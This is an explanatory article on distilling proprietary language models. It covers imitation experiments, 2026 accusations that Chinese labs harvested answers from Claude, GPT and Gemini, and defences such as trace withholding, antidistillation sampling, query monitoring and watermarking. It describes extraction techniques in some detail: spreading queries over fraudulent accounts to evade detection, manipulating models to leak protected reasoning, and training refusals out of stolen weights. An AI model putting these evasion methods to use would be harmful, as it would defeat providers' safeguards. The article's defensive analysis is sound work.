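In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. The makers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They didn't need to query ChatGPT for their main data set, because users had already posted so many conversations online. They gathered about 50,000 dialogues from a sharing website, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They then trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of this material.

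About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated around 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on every test of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the imitators did no better than the same models before imitation training, and some did worse. Training them on more data didn't improve their results.

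Gudibande and colleagues show how the raters could have missed this. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the imitator both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's content was mostly correct and the imitator's was entirely wrong, but the two answers would seem equally confident to a rater who didn't know the subject.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrower task worked much better. Starting from ten sample questions, the researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers about topics in Wikipedia. Training on these quickly raised the student's accuracy on similar questions towards ChatGPT's. Larger base models, the pretrained models that developers start from, also brought steady gains. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would take either far more, and more varied, data or better base models.

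Developers have since obtained both, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to what an imitator can do now. The warning about evaluation still applies, because an imitator learns its teacher's style first, and people who judge answers by reading them may mistake that style for ability.

### Training on worked solutions

Many newer models write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text in which they work through a problem, before the final answer. A trace gives a student much more to learn from than the answer alone. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) measured the difference with three small students, two from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Each set has about 7,500 training problems. The table gives the share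 of test problems that each student solved.

| Student | GSM8K, trained on traces | GSM8K, final answers only | MATH, trained on traces | MATH, final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

The gap probably overstates how much knowledge the traces transfer. A student that learns to reply with a bare number must do all the arithmetic without writing anything down, which would handicap it even if it knew the method. The base model also affects the results. The Qwen student is half the size of the larger Llama student, yet it solved almost three times as many MATH problems after training on traces.

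A developer could also skip the teacher and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and training makes the attempts that reached the right answer more likely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same questions. The main teacher was a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had been through reinforcement learning. In almost every case, reinforcement learning alone produced a more accurate student than distillation alone. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced a more accurate student than either method alone.

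The reason becomes clearer if the student gets several attempts at each problem and a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds. Suppose student A always solves six problems out of ten and never the other four, while student B has a 40% chance on each attempt at any of the ten. With one attempt per problem, A solves 60% and B averages 40%. With 20 attempts, A still solves 60%, but B solves practically all of them. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation makes a student more like B. The loss grows without limit as the student's probability for one of the teacher's tokens approaches zero, so the student learns to give some probability to many kinds of solution, including some it carries out badly. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the ones that work, which it couldn't do if the student never produced them.

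Javaheri and colleagues had limited compute, so they tested the combination only on students with up to 3 billion weights, and leading models are hundreds of times larger. Their result still fits common practice, since many developers alternate the two methods when training their own models.

A stronger model is not always a better teacher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites research in which small models struggled to learn from the reasoning traces of more capable models. A student model may learn less from a correct solution that skips steps or uses techniques beyond its ability than from a plainer one.

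All of these experiments measured the student's accuracy, not its fidelity to the teacher, and later reinforcement learning does not reward a student for keeping the teacher's mistakes. The method is therefore better suited to a developer who wants a competing product than to an attacker who wants a replica to study.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

On 23 February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 per account.

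| Company | Exchanges | Skills the prompts targeted, in Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' requests. It traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

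These figures come from Anthropic's logs. The company says industry partners saw the same actors in some cases, but its account includes no data outsiders could check. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and it uses the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. A seller can count requests but can't see what a customer does with the answers. Klein, a company representative, conceded that Anthropic couldn't precisely quantify the benefit to the Chinese firms, though he called it "meaningful" and "substantial", according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24k fake accounts*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the broadcaster's questions.

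Other American developers complained in the same month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter to a congressional committee in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its work. Google reported a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English.

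Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 10 September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, over nine times the February total for all three firms. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) adds Anthropic's counts for Moonshot (more than 23 million), DeepSeek (12.1 million in 14 days) and Zhipu, also known as Z.AI (more than 3.4 million).

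Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. If so, the two companies had realistic prompts, which outsiders usually lack.

### The American advisory and the replies to it

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

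The advisory lists which models each company allegedly used and for what. For example, the agencies claim that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also say Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop step-by-step reasoning.

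The agencies describe the activity in detail but publish little of their evidence, and one list in their advisory doesn't match the dates they give. They name 12 models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is GPT-5, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, and the advisory dates R1's release to early 2025. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5's answers for later versions, but the advisory doesn't explain the discrepancy.

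None of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026), but some have answered related accusations. *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (VOA, 2026) reports that Moonshot had told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers rebutted an earlier accusation about R1 in 2025.

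The Chinese government rejected the advisory the day after its release. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* quotes Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry, who urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and said China's progress came from its own efforts. The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026) complain in the state-run *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory offers no evidence.

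The Commerce Ministry's defence of distillation as normal practice raises a fair question about what makes it wrong, but does not settle whether the six companies did what the agencies allege. The Straits Times notes that distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. American developers also train on other companies' models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among others, to generate early training data. Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use it. Critics add that the American firms trained on other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly mentions that Anthropic agreed in 2025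 to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

### How much the answers contributed

To measure how much a teacher's answers influenced an imitator, the developer would have to train the imitator twice, once with those answers and once without. No outsider can do this for DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models. Lee, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, propose a way to estimate the influence from a finished model's behaviour. That behaviour can be hard to interpret, since a model might call itself Claude because its developer distilled Claude or because its training data included Claude's answers from public websites.

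In the February case, Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have had more than a negligible effect on a major model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens. The corresponding data set for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion. Interconnects concludes that the Moonshot and MiniMax data could meaningfully improve post-training, the stage after pretraining that refines how a model handles particular tasks, but doubts that it was crucial. These estimates are rough, because the number of tokens per exchange is a guess and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the answers they kept.

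Nathan Lambert took a firmer position in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026). He argues that developers use a teacher's answers mainly to get a new skill started, and that long and difficult work follows, most of it reinforcement learning. As that later work has grown, the teacher's share of the final performance has shrunk. He also thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3, though the agencies claimed otherwise a few weeks later. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by another researcher, also calls the effect oversold, but grants that answers from leading models are an excellent way to start training a model to reason.

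These are informed opinions, not measurements, and they predate the September report in which Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. But they agree with the experiments of Javaheri and colleagues, in which distillation helped most as a preparation for reinforcement learning. On the opposing side, a US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, The Straits Times reports, but no published measurement supports that view either. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called distillation one factor among several.

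Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next large model, GLM-5.5, after American companies made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes one unnamed person who said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the cause. This evidence is indirect and weak, because it rests on one source and new American limits on computing power took effect in the same month. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 that November, based on an existing model and a new design. If the source is right, losing access to another model's answers delays a capable developer but doesn't stop it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* had predicted a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies.

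### What stolen weights would add

An imitator gives good answers mainly on the kinds of task its developer asked the original model about, whereas a thief who copies the weights gets the original's behaviour on every possible input. The campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, and Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement on tasks that were scarce in the imitation data.

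An imitator is especially likely to miss rare abilities. If one ordinary prompt in a million requires some ability, 16 million prompts would contain about 16 examples of it, and 150,000 would most likely contain none. A developer who knows about the ability can ask for it directly, unless the teacher refuses. Refusals protect much better against imitation than against theft of the weights, because a student can't learn from an answer that the teacher never gives, whereas someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away and use the ability behind them. Infobae describes a possible example from Anthropic's September account, in which Zhipu reportedly tried to extract the cyber skills of Claude Fable, found its defences too hard to get past and turned to an older model.

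Anthropic warns that imitators are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a similar warning from White House official Michael Kratsios. Neither source supports the warning with a measurement, but it is plausible because an imitator learns to refuse only if its training data include refusals, and a developer who collects coding answers has little reason to add any. The imitator may still be less dangerous than the stolen original if it never acquired the abilities the safeguards were meant to restrict.

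Distillation is cheap only for a developer that already has a strong base model and the computing power for reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts. According to Exame, Claude Fable costs 50 dollars per million tokens of output, so the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Interconnects estimated would cost between 7.5 and 20 million dollars. The actual cost was probably lower, because the February campaigns used earlier models, and the advisory says that Chinese companies saved money by sharing subscriptions. A thief who steals the weights does not have to train anything and needs only enough hardware to run the model.

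The imitator's developer can choose a smaller and cheaper student and keep improving it until it overtakes the teacher. Interconnects reports that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation within the company. A thief with the weights can do this too, with fewer restrictions. He can compute the original's probability for every token and train a student with the full loss as often as he likes, and he doesn't need an account that someone could close.

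## Limiting and monitoring what the answers give away

An owner who runs a model on their own server controls what each answer contains and who can get one. They can return less information, alter the answers to make them less useful for training, turn away customers whose queries look like attempts to imitate the model, or mark the answers so that they can recognise a copy later. Each of these measures can make the service worse for honest customers.

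None of them works against an attacker without limits. *OML* (2024), a proposal for releasing models that the owner can still control, proves that somebody with unlimited queries and computing power can always defeat the protection. Suppose instead that an imitator sees only *N* answers to random inputs. The owner can keep him from building a copy with an error below *ε*, except with probability *δ*, only if

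*N* < *c* (*d* + log(1/*δ*))/*ε*²

Here *d* measures the complexity of the family of possible models, and *c* is a constant. Rough copies are harder to prevent than close ones, so an owner who wants to prevent only copies with an error below 1% can sell about 25 times as many answers as one who wants to prevent all copies with an error below 5%.

The limit covers every answer that reaches the imitator, no matter how many accounts the answers come through. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have stopped the average account.

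### Returning less

A classifier that returns one of ten labels reveals at most 3.3 bits per answer. If it returns ten probabilities with three decimals each, each answer can reveal up to about 71 bits. For the simple models that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2016, hiding the probabilities raised the number of queries about twentyfold, but the attack was still cheap.

Honest customers use the probabilities too. A hospital might let a classifier decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a doctor. If the hospital receives only labels, it can't tell a diagnosis with a probability of 51% from one with a probability of 99%.

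The reasoning trace is the most useful thing to withhold from a language model's output, because a student model learns much less from final answers alone. According to Javaheri and colleagues, the services for GPT, Claude and Gemini models return a summary of the reasoning instead of the trace. This means customers can't check each step.

An owner can't withhold reasoning when the customer has asked for it. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a proof. Leaving out steps would hinder an imitator, but it would also give the researcher an incomplete proof.

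### Altering the answers

Random errors are a poor defence. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats any defence of a yes-or-no model as a rule that sometimes returns the wrong label. It proves that, for one common way of choosing queries, such a defence raises the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor. Suppose a service flips each answer independently with a probability of 10%. An honest customer who asks once is wrong one time in ten, but an imitator who asks the same question 11 times and takes the majority answer is wrong only about three times in 10,000.

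The owner can prevent this by always giving the same wrong answer to the same question, but must still choose which answers to change. In *Model Privacy*, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) analyse the trade-off between usefulness and protection and conclude that changes work best when the owner designs them to counter a particular kind of attack.

*QUEEN* (2024) does this by exploiting the way an imitator trains. Training moves the imitator's probabilities from their current values *p* towards the answer *y* that the service returned. If the owner can estimate *p*, he returns a false answer instead:

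*ỹ* = 2*p* − *y*

| | Cat | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original's real answer, *y* | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Imitator's current answer, *p* | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Answer the service returns, *ỹ* | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The real answer would have pulled the imitator's probability for "cat" up from 0.50 towards 0.70, whereas the false answer pulls it down by the same amount, towards 0.30. But a customer who wanted to know what was in the photograph now sees "cat" listed as the least likely option. QUEEN therefore alters answers only for queries that it rates as sensitive, and limits how many of those get real answers. An honest customer with unusual photographs may still get false answers.

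Unlike many defences, *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) doesn't assume that imitators send unusual inputs. The owner trains several replacement models to answer ordinary inputs correctly and to be hard for a simulated imitator to copy. The owner then gives every user the models' combined answers, so there is no need to guess which users are imitators.

### Reasoning traces that spoil the student

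A language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and some teach a student less than others. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, make the teacher prefer the continuations that harm a student. They don't know which student an imitator will use, so they take another model as a stand-in, the proxy. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the proxy's loss on a task, such as maths problems, and calculate the direction *g* in which a small change to its weights *θ* makes the loss grow fastest. The owner does this once.
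2. Before each new token, run the proxy twice, with its normal weights and with weights shifted slightly in the direction *g*. For every possible token *v*, calculate how much the shift raises its probability *p*:

   Δ(*v*) = [ln *p*(*v*; *θ* + *εg*) − ln *p*(*v*; *θ*)]/*ε*

3. Draw the teacher's next token with a probability proportional to *q*(*v*) *e*^(*λ*Δ(*v*)), where *q*(*v*) is the teacher's normal probability and *λ* sets the strength of the defence.

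The second step works because if a token becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse at maths, training the proxy to produce that token tends to make it worse at maths.

Suppose the teacher would continue with one word 60% of the time and another 40%, and *λ*Δ is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The defence raises the second word's share to 64%. A word the teacher would hardly ever use stays rare unless *λ* or the word's Δ is large.

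Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on a teacher with 7 billion weights, using a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. The teacher still solved 70% of the problems when the student trained on its traces did worse than one that had never seen them. When the researchers instead made the teacher's choice of words more random in general, its accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student did that badly.

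The accuracy figure doesn't measure all the harm to the answers. In one published example, a teacher model with about 71% accuracy answers a question about a painter's sales with a string of unrelated words, apologises that its main role is to provide a certain kind of web request, and then solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switch to another language when the question was in English, and argues that a test of a defence must also check whether people can still read the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found nonsense words and endless repetition, and proposes changes that are harder to notice. Visible damage annoys customers and also weakens the defence, because an imitator can discard traces that are obviously garbled.

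Another approach rewrites the teacher's traces afterwards, without changing the teacher itself. PART, the method in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), removes self-talk and reorders intermediate conclusions, while keeping the argument readable for people. The resulting loss in performance is modest for an imitator who pays nothing for the research. A student with 32 billion weights scored 46.88% on a set of competition problems after training on the rewritten traces, compared with 54.17% after training on the originals.

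### What further training undoes

Researchers had tested these defences on student models right after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues know of no earlier study that then trained the student with reinforcement learning, as a serious competitor would. They added this step in tests of antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal value.

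Right after distillation, the defence seemed to have worked, because students trained on altered traces did worse than one trained on normal traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared at the two lower strengths. Those students also beat a student trained by reinforcement learning alone, so even the altered traces had helped them. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher was nearly useless. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any company would accept even the 10% loss.

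Summaries did little better as a defence. The researchers reconstructed approximate reasoning from summaries and final answers, including those of commercial Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and trained student models on it. After reinforcement learning, these students gained about as much as students trained on full traces. The researchers conclude that a defence probably fails if it gives away enough to reconstruct roughly how the model reasoned.

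The student models in these experiments were small (half a billion weights in the test of antidistillation sampling), and all the tasks were in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning may repair less of the damage in subjects without such checks.

### Watching the queries

An owner can try to identify imitators by what they ask instead of changing the answers for everyone. PRADA (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) does this for image classifiers. It measures the distance from each new query to the most similar earlier query from the same customer that received the same label. Among ordinary photographs, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many imitators build new queries by slightly changing old ones, which produces too many small or regular distances. PRADA runs a statistical test on each customer's distances and raises an alarm when they no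 longer fit the curve.

In the tests reported in its own paper, PRADA detected every attack known at the time without a false alarm. This suggests that it works against imitators who construct artificial images, but it may miss an imitator with a large collection of real photographs. It also examines each customer separately, so imitators may be able to evade it by splitting their queries among many accounts.

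The owner can slow down a suspicious customer instead of blocking them. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a defence that makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The puzzle gets harder as the customer's queries reveal more about the model. This raised the imitator's computing effort by up to 100 times, while an ordinary customer's effort at most doubled. A customer who is wrongly suspected therefore waits longer but still gets the answer. However, a company that already trains large models probably has enough computing power to solve the puzzles.

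Operators of language models monitor more than the wording of queries. Anthropic's evidence for attributing the February campaigns included shared payment methods and synchronised traffic across accounts. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the American agencies' September advisory recommends sharing intelligence and, when a provider suspects distillation, making targeted changes to the responses.

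### When an imitator's queries look honest

Could a better statistical test catch every imitator? Ari Karchmer studied this in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2022). An observational defence in his sense is a procedure that examines a client's queries and decides whether to answer them. It should have two properties:

- Completeness: a client whose queries follow a distribution that the owner accepts as honest almost always gets answers.
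- Soundness: no client with feasible computing time can obtain answers and use them to build a copy with less than a chosen error, except with a small probability.

Each property is easy to achieve alone. A service that answers everyone is complete, and one that answers nobody is sound.

A program that is hard to learn from random examples could in principle serve honest customers and still be protected from imitators. Suppose its decision depends on ten of 1,000 facts about a person, in a way that an imitator can learn quickly from chosen queries but apparently not from random people's records. If honest customers send such random records, the defence could refuse any client whose queries are more informative than theirs. Honest customers would still get their answers, and an imitator who copied the program would have found a fast way to learn it from random examples, contrary to the assumption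 that none exists.

The defence is weakest at recognising informative queries. Karchmer proves that no efficient observational defence is both complete and sound for models that decision trees of polynomial size can compute. Polynomial size means that the number of questions in the tree grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. The program with ten relevant facts is such a model, because a tree with 1,024 end points can compute it.

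The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. An observer of a parity function can recover its key by solving equations, but only if the answers are right. If a random 10% of them are wrong, the errors spread through the calculation, and nobody knows a feasible way to recover long keys. Karchmer needs a stronger version of the assumption, in which the problem can't be solved even within some running times that grow faster than any polynomial.

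Under this assumption, some feasible learners make queries that no efficient test can distinguish from honest customers' queries. A defence that answers honest customers therefore also answers these learners. The assumption helps the imitator avoid detection, whereas hardness assumptions usually help the person guarding a secret.

Neural networks can compute decision trees, so no efficient observational defence can work for every network either. An owner might still protect a particular family of networks that is hard to learn even from chosen queries. The theorem also covers only defences that judge the queries themselves, which gives operators a reason to rely on payment records, identity checks and high prices instead. The result describes what happens as models grow, so it doesn't establish how many queries an undetectable imitator would need against a service in use today.

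### Marking the answers

An owner who can't prevent imitation may want to prove it afterwards. Quantum copy detection uses a watermark to recognise a program that somebody passed on. An imitator instead trains a new program on the original's answers, so the watermark has to carry over from those answers into the new program.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to mark text. Before each token, a secret key and the preceding text split the vocabulary at random into a "green" part and the rest. The model adds a small bonus to the logits of the green tokens and then chooses as usual. Someone with the key can count the green tokens in a text. If *T* is the number of tokens, *γ* the green share of the vocabulary and *G* the count, the test is

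*z* = (*G* − *γT*)/√(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 400 tokens should contain about 200 green ones. A text with 260 has *z* = 6, a score that only about one in a billion unmarked texts would reach by chance.

A student that trains on marked text picks up a faint preference for the tokens the mark favors. The owner can detect this preference if he collects enough of the student's output. In 100,000 tokens, a green share of 51% instead of 50% gives *z* = 6.3, provided that the tokens are close to independent. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected such training with less than one chance in 100,000 of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the training text was marked.

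The mark is weakest in calculations and code, the kinds of text imitators have wanted most. If two tokens are equally likely and one is green, a bonus of 2 raises the green token's probability from 50% to 88%. But in a calculation or a line of code, the model may give the only correct token a probability of 99.9%. If that token isn't green, the same bonus for green tokens lowers its probability only to about 99.3%, so the text hardly shows the mark. A larger bonus would make the mark easier to detect, but it would also introduce errors into customers' code.

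*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia et al., 2020) puts the mark into a classifier itself. It trains the classifier to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, using the same internal features that it needs for its normal task. An imitator who copies the normal behaviour therefore tends to copy the unusual answers too. The owner could claim ownership of a copy with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries, and the mark lowered the original model's accuracy by less than 0.81 percentage points on average. Because this mark is in the weights, it also identifies a stolen file, whereas a thief who has a language model's weights can generate text without the green-token bonus.

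Neither mark shows who collected the answers, since a developer may pick it up from replies that other people posted online.

### Protected reasoning in July 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts to extract what the company calls protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it worked through a task. OpenAI says the campaign's operators obtained or tried to obtain this reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, not by breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

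According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the service sends the reasoning to the customer's program as an encrypted block, and the program returns it with the next request. This means the provider doesn't have to store it. The customer can't read the block, but the model must be able to read it to continue its work. Keeping the reasoning secret therefore depends on the model's behaviour as well as on the cipher, and anyone who can query the model can try to influence that behaviour.

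The activity began on 1 July at a low level. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, about four per user, which is too few for any sensible cap to catch. It then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI closed the pathway that let people replay other users' encrypted reasoning and now holds back output that might expose a reasoning trace.

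OpenAI hasn't said how many of the requests succeeded or which models they targeted. It says a core group of the users were associated with Moonshot AI, but it published no technical evidence for this and declined to share more, citing security reasons (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

Independent researchers provided better evidence that the weakness was real. They reported related flaws to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and described them in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI confirmed the flaws, and that the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the providers had acknowledged their report. This confirms that the repairs stopped those attacks, but the traces may still be vulnerable to others.

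Secrecy may also matter in court. A trade secret is information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. LawAI considers ordinary answers a weak candidate because anyone with an account can get them, but says unpublished full reasoning chains would be different.

### Anthropic's figures from October

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence of a fall of about 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest from Claude. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* explains that the figure refers to reasoning tokens.

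Anthropic combines three kinds of defence. It restricts where reasoning traces can be used. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting trace, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Anthropic also blocks suspicious requests with a two-stage classifier, a program trained to recognise extraction attempts. Finally, it looks for networks of related accounts and has banned tens of thousands of them, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign.

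The company says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Even that rate can affect many customers when attacks are rare. If a service received a million honest requests and 100 extraction attempts, a 0.1% rate would block 1,000 honest requests, ten times the number of attacks. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, including some from legitimate users. The charge makes repeated extraction attempts expensive, but customers blocked by mistake pay without getting an answer. Some developers have also had to change their software to comply with the new rules.

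Anthropic also bears a cost. It says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

All the performance figures are Anthropic's own, and KultureGeek points out that no independent audit has confirmed them. They are based on token counts from Anthropic's platform, so they would look just as good if distillers had moved to another provider. They also exclude any successful extraction that the company didn't notice. Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques.

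The amount of data is also an imperfect measure of what an imitator gains from it. The lower estimate for Moonshot's and MiniMax's campaigns was 150 billion tokens of all kinds. Cutting a collection of that size by 90% would leave 15 billion, not far below the 20 billion in the corresponding data set for Olmo 3, while cutting it by 99% would leave 1.5 billion. Customers also still receive Claude's final answers and any summaries of the reasoning that the service provides. In their experiments, Javaheri and colleagues found that such answers and summaries were enough to prepare a student model for reinforcement learning.
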